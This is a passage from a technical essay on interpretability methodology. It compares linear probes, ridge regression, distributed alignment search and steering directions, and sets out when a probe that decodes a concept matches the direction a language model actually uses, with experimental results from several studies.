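This second check can rule a candidate out, but passing it may be very weak evidence for the candidate. In the example with the best and worst meals of a reviewer's life, the least squares probe gives each of the six possible inputs a different score, so nothing varies within a group and the check passes even though the probe is 39.2° from u. In 4,096 dimensions, some direction will also appear to predict the output by chance, so a direction found on one set of data needs to be tested on another.

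### Random labels and shuffled targets

The remaining checks concern the probe's accuracy. The best known is the control task, which measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

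| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, but 71% on random labels is still a lot of memorisation.

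A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this reasoning. Its own probing method scored 74% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations hold no information about random labels. A word's random tag is a function of the word, so activations that make words easy to identify also make the tags easy to learn. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers is consistent with this objection. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes word identity easier to read.

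Shuffling the real labels across inputs is a simpler control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times and reported how much of the control task's error the real probe eliminates,

1 − (error of the real probe) / (average error on shuffled targets).

Fully shuffling the labels leaves a probe nothing systematic to learn, so success on held-out inputs suggests luck or a leak between training and test data. The shuffle would not reveal that a probe relies on a confounder, because it also breaks the confounder's link to the label.

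Shuffling labels within groups controls for any confounder the researcher can name. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would work when inserted into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by decoding position. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. It scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random state that worked above a random one that didn't. The real probes beat the shuffled controls by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes scored higher than their controls, so they must detect something beyond position.

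A probe can pass all these controls with a feature that the model never uses, such as emphasis in the two-entry review example.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a probe that succeeds on one must get its information from the input and the architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 film-review sentences through a randomly initialised BERT, averaged each sentence's activations, and trained a probe on them to predict sentiment. The probe's cross-validated accuracy was above chance. The individual correlations between sentiment and the activations' principal components were weak enough that none would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper finds that testing probes against randomised networks eliminates some false discoveries and makes many other effects much smaller.

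This baseline depends on how the researcher fits the probe. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, predicted the positions of people and animals in drawings from the activations of DINOv3, an image network. A probe on the trained network reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.88, and a probe on an untrained copy reached 0.33. But both probes used the same fixed ridge penalty, which constrains the untrained network's probe more because that network's activations vary less. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the probe on the untrained copy reached 0.66.

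A big gap between the trained and random networks shows that training made a property easier to decode. Training could do that even if later layers don't use the property, for example because it correlates with something else they need. A small gap doesn't show that the property is unused, because random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input and a trained network may well use some of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests more specific comparisons, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint, which help show where a property becomes decodable.

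### Properties that the training task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether models use the properties that probes can decode, by controlling what the models had to learn. They trained sentence-processing models on data designed so that the task did not require a particular property, such as verb tense or the number of the subject or object. For comparison, they trained models on ordinary data cut to a similar size. They also trained a version that learned its word vectors from scratch, so that pretrained vectors could not supply the property. Probes decoded the property about equally well whether or not the task required it.

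This is stronger evidence than a comparison with random weights that a network need not use what a probe can decode, because both networks had learned a task. But it doesn't show that any particular property in another network is unused, and the two networks may store the property along different directions even if probes are equally accurate on both. A network could also come to rely on a property that its training task doesn't require. In large language models, it is seldom possible to identify such a property, because almost every property of text helps predict the next word at least occasionally.

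### Reverse probes

An ordinary probe predicts the concept from the activation. Kutluozen and colleagues also predict the activation from the concept, which reveals how much of the activation's variation the concept accounts for. Let z be the vector of k concepts, and write

h = Az + μ + ε,

where ε is whatever part of the activation is uncorrelated with z. The best linear prediction of h from z is Az + μ, and it misses exactly ε. The share of variance it explains is therefore

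R²_rev = tr(A Cov(z) Aᵀ) / [tr(A Cov(z) Aᵀ) + tr Cov(ε)],

where tr, the trace, adds up the variances of all the entries.

To see how the two directions of prediction can come apart, let the first k entries of the activation be the concepts themselves, each with variance 1. Let the other M entries be unrelated to them, each with variance σ². A probe that copies the first k entries recovers the concepts perfectly, so the forward R² is 1 whatever the other entries do. The formula gives

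R²_rev = k / (k + σ²M).

With one concept, σ² = 1 and the 4,096 entries of Llama-2-7B, this is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%.

A value this low may just mean that the activation holds many other things. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compare R²_rev with a ceiling, the share of the total variance in the r largest principal components, where r is the number of concepts that vary independently. In the example, all directions have equal variance, so the ceiling is also 1/4,096 and R²_rev is 100% of it. If the other entries each had variance 4, R²_rev would be only a quarter of the ceiling.

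For a single concept, the reverse probe's weights are c divided by the concept's variance. If the concept is yes-or-no, these weights equal the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. The probe's R² measures how large this difference is compared with everything else in the activation.

In simulations, Kutluozen and colleagues passed two numbers through a fixed random nonlinear map and then through a small neural network with a final linear readout. They trained some networks to report the two numbers and left others untrained. Some training runs also used weight decay, which penalises large weights. Their tests on DINOv3 used the drawings described above.

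| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Simulation, trained without it | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Simulation, untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| DINOv3, trained | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Reverse probes can distinguish the three simulated networks, but forward probes cannot. Weight decay probably matters because a readout needs large weights to extract a number from a low-variance direction, so the penalty pushes the two numbers into high-variance directions. DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling in one of the two drawing styles, compared with 5% for the untrained copy. On photographs of faces, DINOv3 and a second network, CLIP, reached 28% to 36%, compared with 7% to 11% untrained. Probes decoded positions better from the largest DINOv3 model than from the smallest (0.91 against 0.86), but the largest had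 a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26).

The pattern did not hold everywhere. On two standard benchmarks of simple shapes and objects, the trained encoder had the higher forward R² but the lower reverse R². In two of six combinations of network and benchmark, the sign of the difference depended on how the researchers encoded the concepts as numbers. They have not yet applied the method to language models.

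A high reverse R² also doesn't imply that the network uses the concept. In the review example, h = (s + t, t), sentiment explains 1/3 of the activation's variance and emphasis explains 2/3, so the reverse probe scores emphasis higher, even though the sentiment model reads only s. Ordinary probes decode both perfectly. Later layers can read a low-variance direction with large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues present their measures as tests of whether the concepts dominate the activations, and warn that the measures undervalue concepts on sparse or low-variance directions.

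### Does a probe that transfers read the feature the model uses?

A probe that relies on an accidental pattern in its training data should fail on different data. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on another with the same layout of people and animals. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one, so the trained network's advantage was as large under the new style as under the old. The absolute predictions transferred badly without rescaling for the new style, and even with it the R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

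A probe that fails to transfer may still have the right direction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for detecting cyberattack requests failed on long inputs when trained only on short ones. A linear probe that averages its score over tokens could fail this way even with a perfect direction, because a few harmful sentences barely change the average over a very long prompt.

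Hai and Li give an exact version of this point. Suppose only a share α of the inputs mentions the demographic attribute at all, and the rest lie midway between the two clusters. If each group is Gaussian with the same covariance, the best possible AUC is

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With s = 8, the AUC is practically 1 when every input mentions the attribute and about 0.75 when only 30% do. Neither the model nor the best direction has changed. Their experiments show a similar drop, from about 1.0 on matched pairs to between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic mixtures.

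Conversely, a probe can transfer successfully without matching the read direction. If the earlier layers keep writing sentiment and emphasis in the same way, the probe (1, −1) would transfer perfectly from restaurant reviews to film reviews, even in the bad sentiment model, which reads only emphasis. Successful transfer shows only that the activations encode the concept consistently, which matters a great deal for a monitoring tool.

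Transfer is more informative if the researcher compares the probe with the model's output instead of the labels, on data that separates the rival explanations. Suppose sentiment and emphasis have a correlation of 0.9 in the original reviews. The sentiment probe's score then also has a correlation of 0.9 with the bad model's output. On new reviews where sentiment and emphasis are unrelated, that correlation drops to zero, while a probe for emphasis still tracks the output perfectly. This is good evidence against the sentiment probe, but weaker evidence for the emphasis probe, because a third feature might accompany emphasis in both datasets.

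Some rival directions give perfectly correlated readings on every input, so no choice of inputs can show which one the model uses. Suppose an earlier layer writes sentiment equally into two entries of the activation, nothing else affects those entries, and the later layers read only the first. A ridge probe divides its weight equally between the entries, which puts it 45° from the read direction (1, 0). Researchers can tell the two directions apart only by changing one entry while holding the other fixed.

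## Experiments that compare probes with a known or causally trained direction

A probe's direction is easier to judge when compared with an independent estimate of the direction the network uses. Emneby and colleagues train such an estimate on the results of interchanges, then measure how far least squares and ridge probes lie from it. They find, in a paper written for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, that plain least squares gives the most accurate probes but that the networks barely use the directions it picks. The experiments don't meet the conditions of the recovery theorem, so this result doesn't refute it.

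### How distributed alignment search finds a direction

The causal estimate comes from distributed alignment search (DAS). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DAS with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input's value from the source should change the answer to "true". But copying the first hidden unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If we undo the rotation before copying and reapply it afterwards, the answer becomes "true".

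In a large network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Pick a base input and a source input, and work out what the output should be if the base had the source's value of the concept.
2. Rotate both activations with the same orthogonal matrix, copy one or more of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
3. Run the remaining layers, compare the output with the answer from step 1, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.

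With a single copied coordinate, this is interchange along a direction w, and w is all that DAS has to learn.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The best learned rotation produced the right output on nearly every interchange, compared with 60% for the best set of individual units found by brute-force search.

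Two of their other results are reasons for some caution about using DAS as a reference. In untrained networks with a 16-number input, DAS could not systematically change a small network's behaviour, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, because there were so many random directions to search. They also found a subspace in BERT that passed every interchange test for whether one word entails another, but closer analysis showed that it held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the entailment. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an intervention can produce the desired behaviour through a normally dormant pathway.

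### The two testbeds

The first testbed is a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model called Mess3. The model has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.90 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits a token, which is the new state's favourite with probability 0.85. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best the observer can do is keep a belief, the probabilities of the three states given everything so far. The correct prediction follows directly from the belief b:

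P(next token is i) = 0.114 + 0.659bᵢ.

This makes the testbed unusually clean, because a researcher who changes the network's belief can calculate exactly how the output should change.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer with 64 numbers in each activation. For Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear regression on the final activations reproduced this fractal closely. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, but it collapsed to a point when they shuffled the beliefs. They did not intervene on the activations.

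Emneby and colleagues ran the same network on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens, weighting each by its probability. To test a probe, they chose a target belief and made the smallest change to the activation that would bring the probe's reading to that target. They then compared the network's output with the correct prediction for the target belief.

The second testbed is Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The model's next digit gives the decade, and averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected decade between 0 and 9. The probe predicts the person's true birth year from the layer 8 activation on the last token of the name. The experiment tests a direction by swapping the component along it between the activations for two people. If one was born in the 1920s and the other in the 1980s, a perfect direction would move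 the first person's expected decade from about 2 to about 8.

They chose birth years because earlier work had shown that some direction has an effect. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used partial least squares to predict the year that a language model states for each person from the model's activations. This method starts with the covariance direction and adds components until it reaches ordinary least squares. Stopping after a few components therefore regularises the probe, much as a ridge penalty does. When asked for Karl Popper's birth year, Llama-2-13B correctly answered 1902. Pushing the activation one way along the first component moved the answer as late as 1941, and pushing it the other way moved it as early as 1619, though not smoothly. Because Heinzerling and Inui both fitted the probe to the model's outputs and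 regularised it, their results can't separate the effects of these two choices.

### What the probes predict and what they change

Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with about a dozen penalties and kept the probe whose interventions worked best. The table gives mean squared errors. For DAS, the prediction error comes from a linear readout fitted to the directions DAS found.

| Network | Direction | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
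|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Llama, not intervening at all also gives an error of 13.7. The ridge probe achieves about 91% of DAS's improvement, although the researchers used interventions only to choose its penalty. DAS was trained on interchanges, so its success at them is unsurprising. The more informative result is that a probe fitted only to predict birth years comes within 26.3° of the DAS direction. That angle is small for 4,096 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

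The least squares probe on Llama is weakly related to the DAS direction. Their cosine is 0.09, about six times what a random direction would typically have. For the small transformer, the comparison is between planes, and 89.8° is the larger of the two angles between them, so the least squares plane contains at least one direction nearly perpendicular to the DAS plane.

### Why interchange is fair to quiet directions

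One could object that the test is unfair to the least squares directions. The activations barely vary along them, so copying a component from one input to another changes almost nothing.

A true read direction would pass the test even if the two inputs differed very little along it. Suppose the output depends on the activation only through u·h, where u has length one. An interchange along u gives the base the reading u·h_source, so its output becomes the source's output. If the two inputs differ by only 0.002 along u and the network gives them different outputs, the later layers must be sensitive enough to respond to a change of 0.002. The edit on the small transformer is also fair, because it sets the probe's reading to the target value, however small a step that takes.

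A failed interchange is harder to interpret. Along some other direction w of length one, it changes the true reading by

(w·h_source − w·h)(u·w),

which is small if w is far from u but also if the inputs hardly differ along w. Take the DAS direction on Llama as u. Readings along the least squares direction have a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 2.9 along DAS. With a cosine of 0.09, a typical interchange moves the reading by about half a percent of its natural range. Had the cosine been 0.5, it would still have moved it by less than 3%. The flat response therefore rules out the least squares probe as the read direction but doesn't tell us how close it came.

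Emneby and colleagues also tested whether a probe might combine many directions that have an effect only together. They used DAS to search the span of the 100 principal components to which the Llama probe gave the most weight, and found no direction with an effect. Those components hold about 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the search did not cover most of the probe. On the small transformer, seven components hold over 99.9%, and DAS found no effective direction in their span either.

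### How sampling noise fills quiet directions with weight

To see where the least squares weights come from, take one principal component. Let zⱼ be the centred activation's coordinate on it for input j, with variance σ², and let fⱼ be the centred target. Principal components are uncorrelated within the sample, so the ridge cost splits into a separate problem for each one, which is to choose w to minimise

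Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σⱼzⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼzⱼ² + λ) = cov(z, f) / (σ² + λ/n).

Now suppose that the component has nothing to do with the target. Its true covariance is zero, but in a sample of n inputs it will typically be around σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Least squares divides this by σ², which leaves a weight of about

σ_f / (σ√n).

The weight grows without limit as σ shrinks. With a ridge penalty, the denominator can't fall below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero instead. The next table applies the formulas to the Llama experiment, where n is 8,000, σ_f is 1 and the selected penalty λ is 10,000, so λ/n is 1.25.

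| Standard deviation along the component | Chance covariance | Least squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.8 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

The first row matches Llama's largest component, which has a variance of 25,570. The figures somewhat overstate the noise, because any part of the target that the other components explain can't contribute to it. This doesn't change the pattern across rows.

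Statisticians have known about this instability since Hoerl and Kennard proposed ridge regression in 1970. They were concerned with prediction on new data, whereas Emneby and colleagues apply the argument to finding the direction a network uses. The argument explains why least squares should fail to recover that direction, but it doesn't imply that ridge will succeed, because the network might well use a direction with low variance. With λ/n at 1.25, ridge would keep less than 1% of the weight on a component with a variance of 0.01, whether that weight was noise or what the researcher was looking for.

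With a very large penalty, ridge approaches the covariance direction, which ignores a high-variance component if it is unrelated to the target, so ridge doesn't simply pick whatever varies most. On Llama, the chosen probe has a variance of 3.8 and largely ignores the top component, whose variance is about 6,700 times as large.

### How much of the failure is noise?

On Llama, sampling noise explains a good deal. With the probes fitted to 80% of the prompts, the least squares error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. By a standard result for well-behaved data with d dimensions and n prompts, the second least squares error should be roughly 1/(1 − d/n)² times the first. With 4,096 dimensions and 6,400 prompts, this factor is 7.7, so noise alone would raise the error from 0.05 to about 0.39, close to the observed 0.38.

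The same calculation suggests that some of the quiet directions, which ridge suppresses, carry real information about birth years. It implies that least squares with unlimited prompts would have an error of about 0.14, half that of the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues computed the components from one half of the prompts and measured their covariance with birth year on the other half. They report that 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance within three standard errors of zero. This is compatible with many components each carrying a little information. If those 3,976 components contributed equally to the 0.14 difference between the two errors, each would have a correlation of about 0.006 with birth year, well under the standard error of 0.016. More prompts would certainly make the least squares probe more accurate, but it is an open question whether they would also bring its direction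 closer to the one Llama uses.

The small transformer is the more troubling case because its data have no sampling noise. They include every sequence up to length eight, yet the least squares direction still has no effect on the model's behaviour. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to some of the sequences and tested them on the rest, least squares predicted the beliefs more accurately than ridge, with an error of 0.00043 compared with 0.0049.

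A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, yet it accounts for less than a ten-billionth of the variance in the probe's readings. This component may exist only because of rounding. The activations come from the final LayerNorm, which subtracts the average entry from every entry, and in exact arithmetic that leaves one direction with no variance. Dropping the component wouldn't fix the probe, because the other heavily weighted components are inert too. Those components must really covary with the beliefs, and Emneby and colleagues leave open why they do.

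The way the network computes its output suggests an explanation. After the LayerNorm, a linear map gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The correct probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the belief has to be a nonlinear function of the scores. A linear readout from the plane that the network reads can't reproduce that nonlinearity, which would explain why the triangles recovered from the ridge and DAS directions look distorted. Least squares could reduce the distortion by adding small corrections from directions that the network doesn't read. If the activations vary very little along those directions, the corrections need very large weights, which turn the probe towards those directions.

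### Why this doesn't contradict the recovery theorem

The theorem covers probes fitted to the network's own output, but Emneby and colleagues didn't fit any. On Llama, the target was the true birth year, which the model doesn't always get right. The sample had fewer than two prompts per dimension, while the theorem assumes unlimited data. Nobody checked whether the activations were elliptical, or whether the linearity condition held along the direction that Llama reads. Any of these could have moved the least squares probe away from the read direction, and the experiment wasn't designed to identify which one did.

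For the small transformer, the choice of target matters less, since the correct output is a linear function of the belief and the network's output is close to correct. A bigger problem is that the activations are not elliptically symmetric. Any linear projection of elliptical data is elliptical, but these activations project onto a triangular fractal. The theorem also requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is nearly singular. Departures from the linearity condition do the most harm when the link function is curved and some directions have little variance. Both are true of the small transformer, so a modest departure would be enough to do harm.

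This account would be easy to test. If it is right, least squares fitted to the network's own log-odds between tokens should recover the read plane from the normalised activations, once the constant direction is removed. The log-odds are exactly linear in those activations, so recovery would no longer depend on symmetry. Least squares fitted to the network's probabilities should still fail to recover the plane.

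If that is right, ridge helps on Llama by suppressing sampling noise, along with some real information, and on the small transformer by suppressing real information that the network doesn't use.

### Limits of the comparison

Even the best directions give only partial control. On Llama, DAS removes just over half of the intervention error. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the model can't correctly give everyone's birth year, but the mechanism probably also involves more than one direction. A readout along the DAS direction explains only 31% of the variance in birth years, compared with 75% for the ridge probe. The DAS direction is also an imperfect substitute for the direction the model reads, because DAS was trained to produce the source's true decade rather than the answer the model would have given for the source.

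The penalty is hard to choose in practice. Ridge did well when λ was selected by intervention, but a researcher who can run interventions could often train DAS directly. Selecting λ by held-out accuracy requires no interventions, but on the small transformer it yields least squares instead of the ridge probe that worked. The intervention results for ridge and DAS also come from the same data used to fit them. The evidence covers one language model and one property, and the theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes are logistic classifiers.

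Regularisation may also fail when the activation isn't where the network does the relevant work. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave ordinary language models long sequences from hidden Markov models and fitted ridge probes to the leading principal components of the activations, so the quiet directions were gone before the fitting began. They tested the probes with three edits:

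- replacing the entire activation with one from another sequence
- replacing only its leading components
- making the smallest change that gives the probe the reading it would have on the other sequence

In most layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, all three edits moved the prediction towards the other sequence. But when the task required a long memory, probes in the first three layers decoded the belief well and none of the edits worked. The same happened in OLMo-2-1B, a model that performs worse on the task.

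Replacing the entire activation is a useful control. If that doesn't change the output as expected, no direction at that layer and position can, so the probe isn't the cause of the failure. Full replacement fails in Qwen's early layers, plausibly because later layers gather the information again from earlier tokens, which the edit leaves unchanged.

Dai and colleagues also probed for simpler statistics, such as which token usually follows the current one. Probes recovered these statistics accurately on both easy and hard sequences, but editing the statistics changed the model's prediction only on easy sequences, where they are nearly sufficient for prediction. A regularised probe can therefore find a quantity that the model uses on only some inputs.

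### When the mean difference finds a planted feature

Experiments with synthetic activations don't need a trained reference, because researchers choose the direction in which they plant the feature. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used synthetic activations to study the mean difference. They built each activation as a sum of features with overlapping write directions. The target feature's average size differed between the two classes by 0.2 to 1.8. Between 20 and 120 background features were active at a time, drawn at random from dictionaries with up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. In each of 6,000 runs, they computed the mean difference from 400 pairs and measured its cosine with the planted direction.

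The best predictor of that cosine was a signal-to-noise ratio (rank correlation 0.91), defined as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. The cosine had a much weaker correlation with the number of active features (−0.33) and almost no correlation with how much the write directions overlapped.

Most of this follows from the design. If the members of a pair draw their background features independently, the mean difference from n pairs is the planted direction times the gap, plus noise whose squared length is about the total variance divided by n. It follows that

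cosine² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × ratio),

so the ratio should predict the cosine almost perfectly. With 20 active background features, the cosine would be around 0.85 for the largest gap and below 0.2 for the smallest. Overlap between write directions should not matter, because background features that are unrelated to the classes average out of the difference.

The experiment is therefore a good guide to how much data a mean difference needs, but it doesn't test the effect of confounding. In real prompts, background features often differ between the classes. A confounder would lengthen the mean difference and raise the ratio while turning the vector away from the feature. Bhattarai and Alhanai also found that the ratio correlates with how strongly the mean difference steers real language models, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 across six models. They caution that a third factor could cause both. They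 tested only the mean difference, so it is unknown from this experiment whether least squares or ridge would have found the planted direction more often.

### A feature in the magnitude of a projection

A better penalty or more data can't help if the linear signal is zero. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* provides a small trained network with this property. The network predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or names a person. At one hidden layer, all but one of these features have a direction that describes them.

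The eighth feature is whether the text mentions a country. A linear probe for it has an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while a small nonlinear probe reaches 0.99. The network stores the feature along nearly the same direction as food. A positive projection onto that direction means the text mentions food, and a negative one means it doesn't. A projection close to zero, on either side, means the text mentions a country. The squared projection alone predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.98.

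This case is like the model that flags extreme reviews, but in a trained network, so least squares has no linear relationship to fit even if the target is the network's own output. The texts are also balanced, with food and country occurring together about as often as separately.

*Solving the BlueDot puzzle TAIS the velocity ring* describes the same feature as an exclusive-or with food and uses DAS to test it causally. The two descriptions are compatible. Mentioning a country lowers the projection in texts about food and raises it in other texts, so the two slopes cancel when a linear probe is fitted to all the texts together. A linear probe fitted only to texts about food should easily find the direction, just as fitting within clusters did for the symmetric curve. But interchange along that direction would copy the source's food and country values together, because the network reads both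 from the same number.

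## Steering experiments: does the best probe also change behaviour best?

In language models, the direction that best detects a concept tends to steer less well than a direction closer to the mean difference. The gap is large for truthfulness but depends on the experimental setup for sentiment. Steering is easier to run than DAS because it doesn't require training a direction on the results of interventions, but successful steering is weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

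### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Most earlier comparisons pitted one trained probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker test a whole range of directions between the two,

w_λ ∝ (W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where W is the within-class covariance and Δμ is the mean difference. They scale every direction to length one. As with the ridge penalty, raising λ turns the direction toward the mean difference. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in one of their models and several thousand in another. With fewer examples than dimensions, W has no inverse, so the small-λ end is not the true Fisher discriminant. It is the part of the mean difference that lies along directions in which the examples of a class don't vary at all.

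To steer with a direction w, Sadeghi and Becker add a‖h‖w to the activation, so the strength a is relative to the activation's length.

Pushing harder along any effective direction changes the output more, so a fair comparison needs a common limit on the push. Sadeghi and Becker set this limit by the side effect on unrelated text. To measure it, they run the model on 200 neutral sentences with and without the push, and average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-word distributions. This average, K, is zero if the push changes no prediction. They compare all directions at the same small K, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats.

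A short calculation shows which direction this budget favours. Take a small push of length s along a unit vector w, and let b be the average gradient of the behaviour the researcher wants to change. The behaviour changes by about s(b·w). The side effect grows with the square of the push, K ≈ ½s²wᵀGw, where the matrix G measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the neutral sentences are to each direction. Fixing K determines s, and the change in behaviour becomes

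√(2K) · (b·w) / √(wᵀGw).

At equal side effect, the best steering direction is therefore G⁻¹b. At equal steering-vector length, it would instead be b. When the behaviour depends on only one read direction, b is that direction. A probe could thus recover the read direction exactly and still change behaviour less than another direction with the same side effect.

In the earlier example, h = z(1, 0) + t(0.6, 0.8), suppose the behaviour depends on z alone, while the predictions on neutral text are equally sensitive to z and t. A unit step along the exact probe for z raises z by 1.25 and lowers t by 0.75. A unit step along z's write direction raises z by 1 and leaves t unchanged. The probe step therefore has 1.25 times the effect on the behaviour, but its √K is √(1.25² + 0.75²) = 1.46 times as large. When the steps are scaled to have equal √K, the probe has 1.25/1.46, or 86%, of the write direction's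 effect.

### Where detection and steering peak

Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified answers as true or false, and the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe read the first 120 words of a Yelp review. The steering prompt was the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". The steering effect was the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words.

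Detection was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at τ moved the answer margin only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's steering effect, and an intermediate direction did better than both.

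The order of the two peaks is the most robust result. In a sweep over ten depths, steering peaked at directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steers the model. The 60 combinations are not independent, because they come from three models and two concepts. The order also held when Sadeghi and Becker rotated the activation toward the direction instead of adding the direction to it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same level of side effect.

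Geometry accounts for much of the probe's weakness. If only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour, the probe's effect relative to the mean difference's is the cosine between the two directions multiplied by how many times stronger a push the budget allows along the probe. The cosines at τ were 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which predicts 33% to 63% of the mean difference's effect. This prediction located the steering peak correctly in all six cases, but it underestimated the effect for sentiment, where the part of the push perpendicular to the mean difference must also have helped.

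Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, find that comparing an activation's distances to the average true and average false answers matches a trained probe to within 0.02 AUC, and that methods which model the covariance add nothing. This seems to contradict the detection result, but they first project the activations onto two to eight directions chosen by partial least squares, which already does part of the covariance adjustment. Without that projection, the mean difference reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91 across their models, while trained probes reached 0.80 to 0.97. They also steered along a logistic regression direction and shifted Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points, so a probe direction can steer behaviour, although the mean difference might have steered it better.

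### What matched texts removed

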